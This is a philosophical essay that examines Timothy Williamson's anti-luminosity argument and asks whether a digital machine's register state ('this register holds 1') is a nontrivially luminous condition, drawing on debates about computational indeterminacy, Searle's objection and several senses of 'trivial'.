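# Whether purely syntactic machine states are nontrivially luminous

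## Luminosity and the argument against it

In epistemology, a condition is luminous, roughly, if anyone in it is in a position to know that they are in it. Pain is the standard example, since it seems odd that someone could be in pain and have no way of telling. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that almost no condition is luminous, not even pain, and that the exceptions are trivial, such as conditions that always hold or never hold.

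*Cognitive homelessness* (Williamson 1996) says that philosophers are persistently tempted to believe in some realm where nothing is hidden from us. On Williamson's account, this realm was one's own mind for Descartes and everything of interest to philosophy for Wittgenstein. Williamson calls such a realm a cognitive home, and he thinks we have none. The opening of the paper reappears almost word for word in chapter 4 of his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), and later critics and defenders mostly discuss the book's version of the argument.

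A simple digital machine looks like a counterexample. Suppose it has a one-bit register, a small store that the machine can write and read. The bit is sometimes 1 and sometimes 0, so the condition that the register holds 1 obtains only some of the time. Whenever the register does hold 1, the machine can read it and get a 1. If that ability puts the machine in a position to know what the register holds, then this condition is luminous for the machine, whereas Williamson argues that feeling cold is not luminous for people.

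### Cases, conditions and being in a position to know

A case is a possible situation with a designated subject and a designated time. For example, you reading this now is one case, you a minute from now is another, and you at this moment in a world where you stayed in bed is a third. In *Luminosity Regained* (2008), Berker identifies cases with what David Lewis called centred possible worlds. A condition is something that obtains or fails to obtain in each case. For example, the condition that one feels cold obtains in any case whose subject feels cold at the designated time.

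Williamson counts two conditions as the same if they obtain in exactly the same cases. The condition that one is drinking water is therefore the same as the condition that one is drinking H₂O, although a person who has never heard of hydrogen may know that it obtains under the first description but not under the second. Williamson calls the ways a condition can be presented to a subject "guises", and he avoids this problem by using only one guise in each example. The precaution matters for a register too, because the same physical state can be described in many ways.

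Being in a position to know something requires less than knowing it but more than having the capacity to know it. If your keys are in plain view on the desk in front of you, you are in a position to know that they are there, even if you have not looked. Someone in another building with equally good eyes has the capacity to know this but is not in a position to, because they cannot see the desk. The working rule is that if you are in a position to know something and do all you are then able to do to settle the question, you know it. It follows that you can be in a position to know only what is true.

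With these terms the definition is exact:

*A condition C is luminous if and only if, in every case in which C obtains, the subject is in a position to know that C obtains.*

Berker points out that having hands is not luminous, since a person who is blind and paralysed may have hands and be unable to find out. Feeling cold, being in pain and seeming to see a computer are much better candidates for luminosity.

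The definition allows for mistakes. In one of Williamson's examples, a gullible man believes his guru's prediction that he will feel intense pain at midnight, and at midnight he judges that he does when he does not. This error is compatible with luminosity if the man could have corrected it by attending properly. A condition can also be luminous when its absence is not. Even if people who are awake can always know that they are awake, people who are asleep may be unable to know that they are not awake. Likewise, showing that the machine's condition "the register holds 1" is luminous would not show that "the register holds 0" is, or the reverse.

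### The cold morning

Williamson applies his argument to feeling cold, which he regards as about as good a candidate for luminosity as any non-trivial condition. A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing cold, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she attends to whether she feels cold. At first her answer is a firm yes. Later she hesitates, then for a while she cannot say either way, and by noon her answer is a firm no.

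Williamson divides the morning into moments one millisecond apart and numbers the cases from 0 at dawn to *n* at noon. If dawn comes at six, *n* is 21.6 million. The woman's sensations change so slowly that she notices no difference between one case and the next, though she has no trouble telling dawn from noon. Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, illustrates this structure with a row of rods in order of length, where an observer cannot tell any rod from its neighbours by eye but can easily tell the first from the last.

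Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, gives the most compact statement of the argument, in four premises:

- **LUM.** If she feels cold in case *i*, then in case *i* she knows that she feels cold.
- **MAR.** If in case *i* she knows that she feels cold, then she feels cold in case *i* + 1.
- **BEG.** She feels cold in case 0.
- **END.** She does not feel cold in case *n*.

LUM combines luminosity with the story's detail that she is doing all she can to settle the question. Luminosity alone implies only that she is in a position to know, but with this detail it follows that she actually knows. MAR is an instance of a margin-for-error principle, according to which one knows that a condition obtains only if it also obtains in very similar cases.

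At dawn, in case 0, she feels cold by BEG. By LUM she then knows in case 0 that she feels cold, so by MAR she feels cold in case 1. By LUM again, she knows in case 1 that she feels cold, so by MAR she feels cold in case 2. After *n* rounds of these two steps, we can conclude that she feels cold in case *n*, at noon, which contradicts END.

At least one premise is false, and since BEG and END only describe the morning, it must be LUM or MAR. Berker considers a small worry about LUM, that nobody can settle a question within a millisecond, and answers it by stretching the same number of cases over a longer period and letting the sensation change in steps, with time to reflect at each. That leaves a choice between luminosity and the margin for error, and Williamson keeps the margin for error. He concludes that at some point in the morning the woman feels cold but is not in a position to know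 it.

The argument does not identify that case. Weatherson (2004) observes in *Luminous Margins* that the counterexamples it generates are always borderline cases, where the condition only just obtains. So one can accept the argument and still hold that, at dawn, the woman knows she feels cold. Williamson concludes that she stops knowing she feels cold before she stops feeling cold.

### Safety and the margin for error

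Many people initially find MAR plausible. Berker warns against relying on this initial plausibility, since a reader who finds LUM more plausible could just as well keep LUM and reject MAR, and intuitions about very similar cases are notoriously untrustworthy. MAR therefore needs independent support, which Williamson draws from the idea that knowledge requires reliability. He explains reliability in terms of safety.

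Safety is the requirement that one knows something in a case only if it is true in every sufficiently similar case in which one believes it. Srinivasan illustrates this with a person who looks towards the window and believes, correctly, that it is raining outside. What the person sees, however, is a picture of rain on a screen that a prankster has placed there. The person does not know that it is raining, because the screen would have produced the same belief if the rain had just stopped. Berker's example is a pessimist who believes that his lottery ticket will lose. He may well be right, but the ticket could easily have won while he still believed that it would lose.

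Nobody in this debate has a formula for "sufficiently similar", and Williamson does not think one is necessary. In his view, the phrase is vague in the same way as "know", and we have to apply both by judging particular cases.

Safety does not by itself yield MAR, because it excludes only false beliefs in nearby cases, whereas MAR excludes nearby falsity whatever the subject believes. Suppose the woman stops believing that she feels cold in the same millisecond in which she stops feeling cold. In case *i* her belief is true. In case *i* + 1 she neither feels cold nor believes that she does, so that case contains no false belief that would make her belief in case *i* unsafe. Williamson grants the distinction. Someone watching a small child at close range may be in no danger of wrongly believing that the child is not falling, even though the child is in danger of falling.

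One could try to close the gap by strengthening safety, so that a proposition cannot be known if it is false in a nearby case. MAR would then follow, but the stronger requirement is hard to believe. Berker imagines looking at a green leaf that could easily have been brown or have already dropped from the tree. Surely one can still know that one is seeing a green leaf. Weatherson shows that the requirement is also too weak in places. A man guesses that 193 plus 245 is 438. What he believes is true in every possible situation, so it meets the requirement, but a lucky guess is not knowledge. He could easily have guessed 338 instead. Weatherson takes this as a reason to apply safety to the belief, which might have had a different content, rather than to its actual content.

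The argument also requires that a subject's beliefs, or her confidence, change little between similar cases. If the woman is nearly as confident in case *i* + 1 as she was in case *i*, on nearly the same basis, and what she is confident of is false in *i* + 1, that counts against her having known it in *i*.

Williamson's main defence of MAR uses the woman's confidence, meaning the degree to which she relies on something as a premise when deciding what to do, rather than the odds at which she would bet. Weatherson objects that near-equal confidence in the next case is not part of the story, while Berker accepts it as part of the description. The text supports Berker, since Williamson states that her confidence declines gradually. But the example then concerns subjects whose confidence declines in this way, and Srinivasan, who defends the argument, acknowledges that it rests on an empirical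 assumption about creatures like us.

### The comparison with the heap

Williamson's argument proceeds by many small steps, as does the sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap. In a familiar version of the paradox, a man with no hairs on his head is bald, and if a man with *i* hairs is bald, so is a man with *i* + 1. Therefore a man with a hundred thousand hairs is bald. Something is wrong with that reasoning, and perhaps the same thing is wrong with Williamson's.

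The two arguments differ in how their premises link up. In the baldness premise, "bald" appears on both sides of the conditional, so the consequent of each instance is the antecedent of the next, and the instances lead from the starting point to the absurd conclusion without any further premise. In MAR, "knows" appears only in the antecedent. If she knows in case 0 that she feels cold, MAR implies that she feels cold in case 1, but not that she knows it. MAR can be applied again only if she does know it, and only LUM provides the step from feeling cold to knowing.

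A small model shows that MAR, BEG and END are consistent. Suppose the woman feels cold up to and including case 1,000 but knows it only up to case 990. BEG and END are true, and so is MAR at every step, because whenever she knows that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later. In the ten cases from 991 to 1,000, she feels cold without knowing it. No similar model makes the baldness premise true together with the corresponding claims about the first and last cases.

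Williamson also considers what happens when the vague terms are made precise. If "bald" is given an exact cut-off, the instance of the baldness premise that straddles it becomes plainly false. But if "feels cold" is given an exact cut-off, using a physiological measure that the woman cannot take, MAR remains as plausible as before. The case for MAR depended on how finely she can tell her sensations apart, which a sharper definition does not improve.

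Weatherson accepts the difference but notes that avoiding paradox does not make a premise true. Vagueness can also return when one tries to derive MAR from safety. The most obvious extra premise is that if the woman believes she feels cold in case *i*, she still believes it in case *i* + 1. Berker points out that this is a heap premise. If she believes at dawn that she feels cold, applying the premise enough times implies that she still believes it at noon. Srinivasan agrees and replaces it with a weaker claim about what the woman believes in some similar possible case. The comparison with the heap therefore fails as an objection to MAR, though it rules out the quickest argument for it.

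### What Williamson takes to follow

The argument extends beyond feeling cold to other conditions that can cease by imperceptible steps while the subject considers whether they obtain. Pain subsides gradually, so being in pain is not luminous. Nor is seeming to see a purple patch, since the look of the patch can fade gradually. People also gain and lose knowledge gradually, and Williamson infers that knowing is not luminous either, so a person may know something and yet be unable to tell that she does. He disagrees here with John Cook Wilson, an earlier holder of his chair at Oxford, who, as Williamson recounts, treated the difference between knowing and not knowing as always accessible in principle to the thinker. Williamson allows that we often know our own states without observing ourselves, but he denies that any interesting state guarantees such knowledge.

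The result plays a large part in Williamson's account of evidence. Someone who watches the sun rise from pitch darkness to full daylight has very different evidence at the end than at the start, but it changes by steps too small to notice, so at some moments they are not in a position to know exactly what their evidence is. This bears on scepticism about the external world. A sceptic compares an ordinary person with a victim of perfect deception, to whom everything appears the same. If both could always tell what their evidence was, they would have to have the same evidence, and the ordinary person would seem no better placed to know anything. Williamson denies that they can always tell what their evidence is. He concedes that this does not show that their evidence differs. Showing that takes a positive theory, and his own is that one's evidence is simply what one knows.

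If being rational means respecting one's evidence, and one cannot always know what one's evidence is, then one cannot always know what rationality requires. Berker explains why many philosophers resist this conclusion. Rationality seems to be a matter of doing the best one can with what one has, and it sounds strained to call someone irrational for breaching a standard she could not have detected even on reflection. Williamson replies that no standard meets this demand for detectability. Appealing to what *appears* to be one's evidence does not help, because appearances also change gradually. He adds that a method can still be useful if people can usually tell when they are following it. This reply is only as strong as MAR, however, and Berker concludes that Williamson obtains his controversial epistemology by assuming an equally controversial philosophy of mind, on which our beliefs about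 our own states can fail to match those states even after ideal reflection.

In the theory of meaning, Williamson's opponent is Michael Dummett, who held that meaning is transparent, in that anyone who attaches a meaning to each of two words must know whether the meanings are the same. But a person's use of two synonyms can gradually diverge, first in tone and later in what the words apply to, and Williamson's argument applies to that series of changes as it did to the morning example. Dummett also wanted to explain a sentence's meaning by the conditions that warrant asserting it rather than the conditions that make it true, because truth-conditions may obtain when no speaker can recognise that they do. But the warrant for asserting that it is raining can also fade gradually as the rain thins out, so if Williamson is right, a speaker may have that warrant without being in a position to know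 that they have it.

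## What "this register holds 1" says

The sentence "this register holds 1" can name at least three conditions, and whether the condition is luminous depends on which one is meant. The sentence can mean that the voltage at some point in a circuit is above a threshold. It can mean that the register is in a particular one of two states to which the rest of the machine responds differently, whatever the voltage of that state. Or it can mean that the register represents something, such as the number one, or that a door is open. These can be called the physical, the symbol and the semantic condition.

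### One register, three conditions

Suppose a register stores its bit as a voltage. In normal operation the voltage is either between 0.2 and 0.7 volts or between 1.0 and 1.5 volts, and a sensor on the front door drives it into the upper range whenever the door is open. The door is open now and the register is at 1.3 volts, so all three conditions are met.

If the chip warms up and the voltage sags to 1.1, the rest of the machine carries on as before, so the exact voltage does not matter to the symbol. A threshold condition, such as the voltage being above 0.85, survives the sag, and only a bigger change separates it from the symbol condition. Suppose an engineer replaces the circuit that reads the register with one that responds in one way to anything below 2 volts and in another way to anything above. The register still stands at 1.3 volts, but the machine now behaves as it used to when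 the register stood at 0.4, so the threshold condition obtains without the symbol condition. The symbol condition can also obtain without the threshold condition, since a designer could have stored the same bit as the direction of magnetisation in a metal film.

The semantic condition can change while the voltage and the reading circuit stay the same. If someone moves the sensor to the back door, the same state represents something else. The number a state represents also depends on the format. In two's complement, the usual format for signed numbers, the leftmost bit counts negatively, so a one-bit signed number is −1 when its bit is 1. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir describe a machine that adds or multiplies depending on which numbers its states represent. It adds when it takes 2 and 3 to 5. If the state that represented each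 number *x* represents 2 to the power *x* instead, the same machine multiplies, taking 4 and 8 to 32. Slide rules work on this principle. The user adds two lengths, and the logarithmic scale turns the sum into a product.

If we consider only cases in which the voltage stays within its two ranges and nobody has changed the reading circuit, the threshold condition and the symbol condition hold in exactly the same cases, so by Williamson's standard they are one condition described in two ways. They are two conditions only because one can hold without the other in other possible cases, such as the one with the replaced circuit.

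### Digital symbol types

What makes 1.1 and 1.3 volts the same symbol is how the rest of the machine responds to them. The reader of a register is the part of the system whose later workings depend on what the register holds. Two voltages belong to one *symbol type* if exchanging one for the other would make no difference to any later symbol in the machine. In notation, let *s* be the function that takes each voltage *v* to its type, and let *m* be the symbols in the rest of the machine. The next symbols then depend on *v* only through *s*(*v*):

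next symbols = *F*(*m*, *s*(*v*))

The definition mentions later symbols rather than later voltages because a slightly lower input voltage may well produce a slightly lower output voltage. It therefore can't define the types of one register without defining those of the whole circuit. Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, similarly defines digits and the components that process them in terms of each other.

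Philosophers disagree about what makes a representation digital. Nelson Goodman's answer in *Languages of Art* concerns the set of available marks. Lewis's *Analog and Digital* summarizes it as follows. Digital marks are *differentiated*, meaning that for any mark one can in theory determine exactly which other marks are copies of it and which numbers they represent. Analog marks, such as the positions of a pointer on a smooth dial, are *dense*, meaning that between any two that are not copies of each other there could be a third that is a copy of neither. Lee notes that for Goodman the distinction does not depend on what the marks denote, so the same marks can take on different denotations and remain digital.

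Lewis objects that differentiation is not enough. Some analog computers take in numbers as settings of a variable resistor, with 137 ohms for the number 137. If the resistor is a switch with many positions, each of which puts a certain number of one-ohm resistors into the circuit, its settings are fully differentiated, yet the computer is still an analog one. Lewis's own definition starts from a physical quantity *B*, such as a voltage, and a step function of it. With two values and one transition point *a*, the function is:

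*U* = 0 if *B* ≤ *a*, and *U* = 1 if *B* > *a*

Lewis calls *U* differentiated if *B* does not take values at or near *a* in the systems concerned. For him, digital representation uses combinations of several such few-valued quantities, as when 36 voltages, each positive or negative, make up a binary numeral. By that standard, a one-bit register is a single digit of a digital representation, whereas Goodman's test would count it as digital by itself.

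On John Haugeland's account, as summarized in The Open University's *Interpreted automatic formal systems*, a computer must read and write its 1s and 0s with complete reliability and allow no values in between. Goodman requires only that one could in theory tell the marks apart, while Haugeland requires the machine's own processes to succeed in doing so. Haigh goes further in *Defining Digitalities I*, arguing that being digital is a feature of how a person or a machine reads an object, as encoding symbols from a finite set, and not of the object itself.

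The definition of a symbol type given above relies on the reader, as Haugeland and Haigh do, because without a reader the register would have voltages but no symbols. The definition also requires Lewis's gap around the transition point. At 0.85 volts the reader might respond either way, and the register would hold no definite symbol.

### A gate that computes AND or OR

The definition sorts voltages into types but does not name the types. Engineers often call the high range 1 and the low range 0, but the hardware does not require this, and the choice affects which logical operation a circuit performs. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a gate with two inputs and one output. The output is between 1.0 and 1.5 volts if both inputs are in that range, and otherwise between 0.2 and 0.7 volts. They credit the electronic engineer Ralph Slutz with a similar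 example from about 1950.

| Inputs | Output | With high as 1 and low as 0 | With high as 0 and low as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The third and fourth columns describe the same circuit. In the third, the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, which is AND. In the fourth, the output is 1 if at least one input is 1, which is OR.

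Logicians call AND and OR *duals* because exchanging 1 and 0 throughout the table for one produces the table for the other. NOT is its own dual, so a gate that turns low voltage into high and high into low computes NOT whichever range we call 1. Fresco and colleagues point out that a circuit built only from self-dual parts is itself self-dual, so relabelling does not affect what it computes. But this does not help settle what the register holds. In a machine made only of NOT gates, we would know which function each gate computes and could still call either voltage range 1.

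The two states have different roles at the AND/OR gate. A single low input is enough to make the output low, but a single high input is not enough to make it high. This asymmetry holds under both labellings. If high is 1, a single 0 gives 0, and if low is 1, a single 1 gives 1. So we can pick out the low state as the one that prevails at this gate, without using a numeral or a voltage. In a machine with only NOT gates, the two states have mirror-image roles, so we would have to single one out in some other way, for example by its voltage.

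### When the grouping is open too

Relabelling leaves the types themselves alone. Shagrir, in *Content, Computation and Externalism*, describes a device in which even the types are open. It has two gates that share a pair of inputs, and both gates respond to three ranges of voltage rather than two:

- The first gate emits 5 to 10 volts if both inputs are above 5, under 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and 2.5 to 5 volts otherwise.
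- The second gate emits 5 to 10 volts if exactly one input is above 5, under 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and 2.5 to 5 volts otherwise.

If we count voltages below 5 volts as 0 and the rest as 1, the first gate computes AND and the second computes exclusive OR, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. Together their outputs form a two-digit binary numeral for the sum of the inputs. For example, inputs of 1 and 1 give 10, which is two in binary. If we instead count only voltages below 2.5 volts as 0, both gates compute OR and the device no longer adds.

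Suppose that a register supplying one of the inputs is at 3 volts. It holds 0 under the first grouping and 1 under the second. Moving the boundary between the types changes the cases in which "holds 1" obtains, so by Williamson's standard it becomes a different condition. If we instead keep the types fixed and swap their labels, "holds 1" in the old labelling obtains in exactly the same cases as "holds 0" in the new one, so the two are one condition. Papayannopoulos and colleagues call the indeterminacy about grouping functional and the indeterminacy about labels interpretative, and they complain that earlier discussions usually failed to distinguish them.

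### Whether "1" needs an interpretation

Shagrir holds that his device has both structures at once, and that we can safely treat both as intrinsic to it. But cognitive science describes a system by the one structure that underlies a given task, such as working out depth from the differences between the two eyes' images. Since the hardware contains several structures, something else must determine which one that is, and Shagrir argues by elimination that it is the content of the system's states. Only abstract features of that content matter. If a neuron fires at 0 to 5 millivolts for green objects and at 5 to 10 for red ones, the boundary between its states belongs at 5, and it would still belong there if the neuron responded to round and rectangular objects instead. Shagrir therefore needs an interpretation to say which structure the system computes with, but not to say which state a register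 is in within each structure.

Mark Sprevak argues from the simpler AND/OR case that a computation's identity depends on content, because we cannot tell which gate we have until we know whether 5 volts represents 1 or 0. Dewhurst reports that by "content" Sprevak means only a basic relation of reference between a state and something else, which need not involve any thinking agent.

Dewhurst agrees that the hardware doesn't determine whether a gate computes AND or OR, but he says it does determine the digits. He compares a gate that gives 5 volts only if both inputs are 5 volts with one that gives 5 volts if at least one input is. Either could serve as an AND gate under a suitable labelling, but if we put both in one machine, their voltage tables are enough to distinguish them. He counts three digits in Shagrir's device, one for each voltage range to which it responds differently, and regards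 any grouping into two as our choice, irrelevant to the computation itself.

This view has drawbacks, some of which Dewhurst concedes. It implies that a three-range adder and a two-range adder don't perform the same computation, and taken to its extreme, it might imply that no two physical machines ever do. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical and a hydraulic AND gate would compute different functions. So would two electrical AND gates, if one worked between 0 and 10 volts and the other between 50 and 100.

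Defining the register's digits by voltage turns the symbol condition back into a physical one. We can avoid this by keeping Dewhurst's finest grouping and leaving out the voltages. Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe a similar gate this way, replacing its three voltage ranges with the letters A, B and C. The resulting table fits any device with the same pattern of responses, whether it runs on electricity or water. Grouping the three states into two also gives conditions, such as the register being in state A or state B, and whether these obtain is just as definite.

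### Searle's objection and the replies

All this assumes that a machine has symbol states before anyone describes it, which John Searle denies. His Chinese Room argument was meant to show that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, he adds that syntax is not intrinsic to physics either. He makes the full case in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*. The argument starts from the textbook definition of computation as the manipulation of symbols. Every symbol is a physical thing, but physics does not define what makes something a symbol, or what makes two symbols the same. He concludes that we assign computation to physical systems rather than discover it in them, and that we could never discover that the brain is intrinsically a digital computer.

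Preston distinguishes two arguments in Searle. The first is that computation is trivially easy to find. Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it matched the program's formal structure. The second is that syntax is relative to an observer. Searle considered this argument more fundamental, because stricter rules about what counts as a computation would not answer it.

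David Chalmers replies to the wall example. According to Papayannopoulos and colleagues, he holds that a physical system implements a computation only if it matches the program's states and also meets causal and modal constraints. Modal constraints concern what would have happened in other circumstances. The register meets them, since the machine would have followed a different path if the register had been at 0.4 volts instead of 1.3. But there is no reason to think that altering the wall molecules that supposedly encode a keystroke would suitably alter the ones that supposedly encode the screen. Chalmers accepts that some systems, such as Shagrir's device, perform several computations at once, and does not find this alarming.

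Gualtiero Piccinini, in the blog post *Computation without Representation*, accepts that people can interpret computations, but he thinks a computation's identity depends on its functional properties, as given by an explanation of the mechanism, and not on the interpretation. When a device has several structures, he thinks its interaction with its immediate surroundings determines which one is computational. Shagrir and Frances Egan have disagreed about whether surroundings can do this without content. Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, considers a gate that we explain as OR in one setting and as AND in another, and argues that what the voltages represent makes the difference. Egan, in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir*, answers that the relevant outside facts are causal facts about how voltages at the sensors affect behaviour. If Egan is right, a register's surroundings can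 help determine which symbol it holds without giving that symbol a meaning.

Searle could respond that "path" and "mechanism" are also descriptions we impose. But his conclusion does not follow just because physics does not define "same symbol". Physics does not define "key" either, and keys come in many shapes and materials, yet whether a particular key opens a particular lock does not depend on how anyone describes it. An engineer can test whether the reader responds the same way to 1.1 and 1.3 volts, and may be surprised by the result. We have some latitude in choosing which physical quantities to describe and in how much detail, but Fresco and colleagues treat that choice as a scientific hypothesis about the system, which can be wrong. Searle's argument is much more convincing when applied to the numerals and truth-values that we attach to the states.

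### Which condition to ask about

The symbol condition is the best candidate for luminosity. The exact voltage is a poor candidate because the machine's later symbols are the same at 1.1 volts as at 1.3, so the machine cannot use the reader to tell which it is. Which side of a threshold the voltage is on is a better candidate, although the voltage can drift towards the threshold as gradually as the woman's feeling of cold fades. The semantic condition can depend on facts outside the machine, such as which door the sensor is on, and these can change without affecting what the reader receives.

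If labels are conventional, we can still identify the symbol condition by its role, for instance as the condition that the register is in the state that makes the program jump to another instruction. Swapping the labels doesn't change when that condition obtains. But the machine would then know less than "this register holds 1" suggests. It could know that the register is in this state rather than the other, but not, from that alone, that it holds the number one or the value "true". If Searle were right that the grouping of voltages is conventional too, one observer could count 1.3 volts as the same symbol as 0.4 while another did not, and no fact about the machine would make either of them wrong. There would then be no symbol condition for the machine to know, only the observers' ways of describing the machine.

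## When a luminous condition is trivial

Suppose that whenever a machine's register holds 1, the machine is in a position to know that it does. This would count against Williamson only if the condition were nontrivial, since he accepts that trivial conditions can be luminous. But he does not define "trivial", and philosophers who summarize his conclusion describe the exempt conditions in different ways.

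### What Williamson exempts

After the cold morning example in *Knowledge and Its Limits*, Williamson asks which features of a condition his argument relies on. The argument begins with a case where the condition obtains and ends with one where it does not, so it cannot apply to a condition that obtains in every case or in none.

A condition that never obtains is automatically luminous, because luminosity requires something only of the cases in which a condition obtains. By Williamson's standard, there is strictly only one condition that always obtains, but it can be presented under many guises. Anyone who understands it as the condition that one is cold if one is cold is in a position to know that it obtains. But if it is presented using a mathematical truth that nobody has proved, perhaps nobody is in a position to know that it obtains. Williamson therefore calls the condition luminous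 only under a simple tautological guise, and only if the subject of every case has the concepts needed to formulate the tautology.

He separately treats eternal conditions, which always obtain if they ever do. His example is the condition that one felt cold at midnight on New Year's Eve 1999. Some people felt cold then and others did not, so the condition obtains in only some cases. But nobody can pass gradually from having felt cold then to not having felt cold then, and the argument needs such a change.

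A simpler argument shows that many eternal conditions are not luminous. A woman who remembers that midnight clearly in January 2000 may have forgotten it by 2020 and have no record to consult. In 2020 the condition still obtains, but she is no longer in a position to know that it does. So an eternal condition can be luminous only if nobody who is in a position to know that it obtains can lose that position. Williamson's candidate is the condition that one is S, where S is a particular person. This condition obtains only in cases whose subject is S, so it is luminous if S is always in a position to know that she is S. She can know this without knowing her own name. Williamson wonders whether a science-fiction story in which S gradually replaces someone else could extend his argument to this condition, but he does not pursue the idea.

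Williamson's argument also exempts conditions that obtain whenever one considers them. The argument assumes that the subject considers the same question throughout. To consider whether one is entertaining the proposition that it is raining, one has to entertain that proposition, so nobody can gradually stop entertaining it while still considering the question. Williamson says that, for all his argument shows, this condition is luminous. He calls such examples "a very minor limitation", although the condition is neither eternal nor one that obtains in every case or in none, since people entertain the proposition only some of the time.

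The next chapter of the book gives a stranger example, someone who knows a proposition, knows that she knows it, and so on without end. What she knows entails that she is in this state, so the state seems to be luminous. Williamson suggests that his argument may fail here because nobody could enter or leave the state gradually. One would have to jump from finitely many levels of knowledge to infinitely many. He regards knowledge of this kind as a convenient idealization, like a frictionless plane.

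Williamson concludes that "luminous conditions are curiosities", remote from our ordinary interests. His example of the cold morning supports only the claim that a condition is not luminous if we can pass gradually between its obtaining and its not obtaining while considering it throughout. Calling all the remaining conditions curiosities requires a further judgment about what people care about, and one could accept the argument and reject that judgment.

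Other philosophers' summaries of Williamson's conclusion differ on which luminous conditions it allows. Berker defines a trivial condition as one that obtains in every case or in none, and Smithies gives the same definition in *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency*. Jenkins (2018), in *Luminosity in the stream of consciousness*, takes the conclusion to be that there are no *significant* luminous conditions, and Wolfgang Schwarz writes of *interesting* ones. Srinivasan says that Williamson's central point is that any luminous conditions are curiosities, and that he does not deny that there could be some. If entertaining the thought of rain is luminous, it is a counterexample to the claim that only trivial conditions are luminous, as Berker and Smithies define "trivial", but it may not be a counterexample to the claim about significant or interesting conditions.

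### Four senses of "trivial"

We can separate four things that someone might mean by calling a condition trivial:

- It is *modally trivial* if it obtains in every case of the domain considered, or in none.
- It is *eternal* if, for a given subject in a given possible world, it obtains always or never.
- It is *self-verifying* if judging that it obtains is enough to make the judgment true.
- It is *unimportant* if nothing of interest depends on it.

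Every modally trivial condition is eternal, but some eternal conditions, such as having felt cold on a certain night, are not modally trivial. A self-verifying condition need not be luminous. Self-verification rules out false judgments that the condition obtains, whereas luminosity requires that the subject be in a position to know that the condition obtains whenever it does. For example, a baby may be thinking but lack the concepts to judge that it is.

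Importance does not always match the other three. A given large number is prime in every case or in none, yet the security of an encryption scheme may depend on whether it is prime. Whether a person has an odd number of hairs varies from case to case but rarely matters. Still, modally trivial conditions often seem unimportant because learning that one obtains tells you nothing about which case you are in. Learning that a condition obtains normally rules out the cases where it fails, but here there are no such cases. A mathematician who proves a theorem does learn something, but not which of several possible situations she is in.

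"Nontrivial" also appears in Rice's theorem, a well-known result of computability theory, where a property is nontrivial if some but not all of the sets that programs can list have it. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no general method can tell from an arbitrary program whether the set it lists has a given nontrivial property. The theorem concerns what arbitrary programs produce, so it does not prevent a machine from reading one of its own bits.

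### "I exist", "I am here now" and "I am thinking"

The philosopher David Kaplan developed a logic for indexicals, words like "I", "here" and "now" whose reference depends on the context. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he stipulates that the agent of a context, the person "I" refers to, exists in the context's world at its time and is located at its place. "I exist" and "I am here now" are therefore true in every context, but neither is a necessary truth. If Mary says "I exist", she says something true, even though she might never have been born.

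Williamson's cases also have a designated subject and time. If the subject has to exist at that time, then existing is modally trivial, even though each person's existence is contingent. Berker uses existing as his example of a condition that obtains in every case. Williamson says only that it might be one, on a sufficiently restrictive understanding of a case. If we allow a case whose subject is Napoleon and whose time is 1950, existing is modally nontrivial, and it is not eternal either, since people are born and die. On both understandings, existing is self-verifying, because only someone who exists can judge anything.

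The condition of being at one's own location obtains in every case whose subject has a location. The judgment "I am here now" cannot be false, because "here" refers to wherever the person judging is. Recorded speech is a possible exception. "I am not here now" on an answering machine seems to be true when the owner is out, and the simplest way to account for such messages is to allow contexts whose agent is not at the context's location. "I am here now" is then no longer true in every context.

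Even without recordings, knowing that one is here is of little practical use. A lost hiker knows that she is here, but this does not help her, because it would be true wherever she was. She wants to know whether she is, for example, north of the river. That is a different condition, since it obtains in different cases, and it is not luminous.

"I am thinking" is less trivial than the other two. Williamson allows that thinking might obtain in every case if we count only cases with thinking subjects. But if we include people in dreamless sleep, the condition is modally nontrivial, and it is not eternal, since people fall asleep and wake up. It is still self-verifying, because judging is a kind of thinking. Williamson touches on this in discussing an old Oxford slogan, that knowledge makes no difference to the known. He finds it too crude, and suggests that knowing that one is thinking makes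 a difference to one's thought.

Jenkins gives reasons to think that two kinds of thinking, judging and deliberating, are luminous. A person can accept something as a judgment, a supposition, or an assumption for practical purposes, and one promising explanation is that which of these she is doing depends on what she takes herself to be doing. If so, nobody judges without taking herself to be judging. As for deliberating, suppose someone working out the quickest way home judges that the train takes thirty minutes and then that the bus takes an hour. Jenkins argues that if she had lost track of what she was doing before the second judgment, that judgment would not have been part of deliberating about the way home.

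A reviewer objected that people say things like "I spent five minutes staring at the map before I remembered that I was trying to figure out the quickest way home". This natural remark suggests that someone can keep trying to work something out after losing track of the fact that they are doing so. Jenkins could reply that the deliberation had stopped in the meantime, though this would be more convincing if we had some way to tell that it had stopped other than the person's losing track. Jenkins does not need to settle the matter, because Jenkins aims only to show that Williamson's argument does not rule out these candidates. They are modally nontrivial, and it would be odd to call them curiosities, since judging and deliberating make up much of conscious life.

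### Four registers

Registers differ in the same ways. For now, the domain contains every possible situation in which the subject is a machine of a certain design that is running and in working order. The table applies three of the senses to "this register holds 1" for four kinds of register. It leaves out importance, which depends on what the rest of the machine does with the bit.

| Register | Modally trivial? | Eternal? | Self-verifying? |
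|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired to 1 | Yes | Yes | No, since it holds 1 whatever the machine judges |
| Written once at manufacture | No | Yes | No |
| Freely rewritable | No | No | Depends on how the machine reads it |
| Read only by code that runs when it holds 1 | No | No | Nearly |

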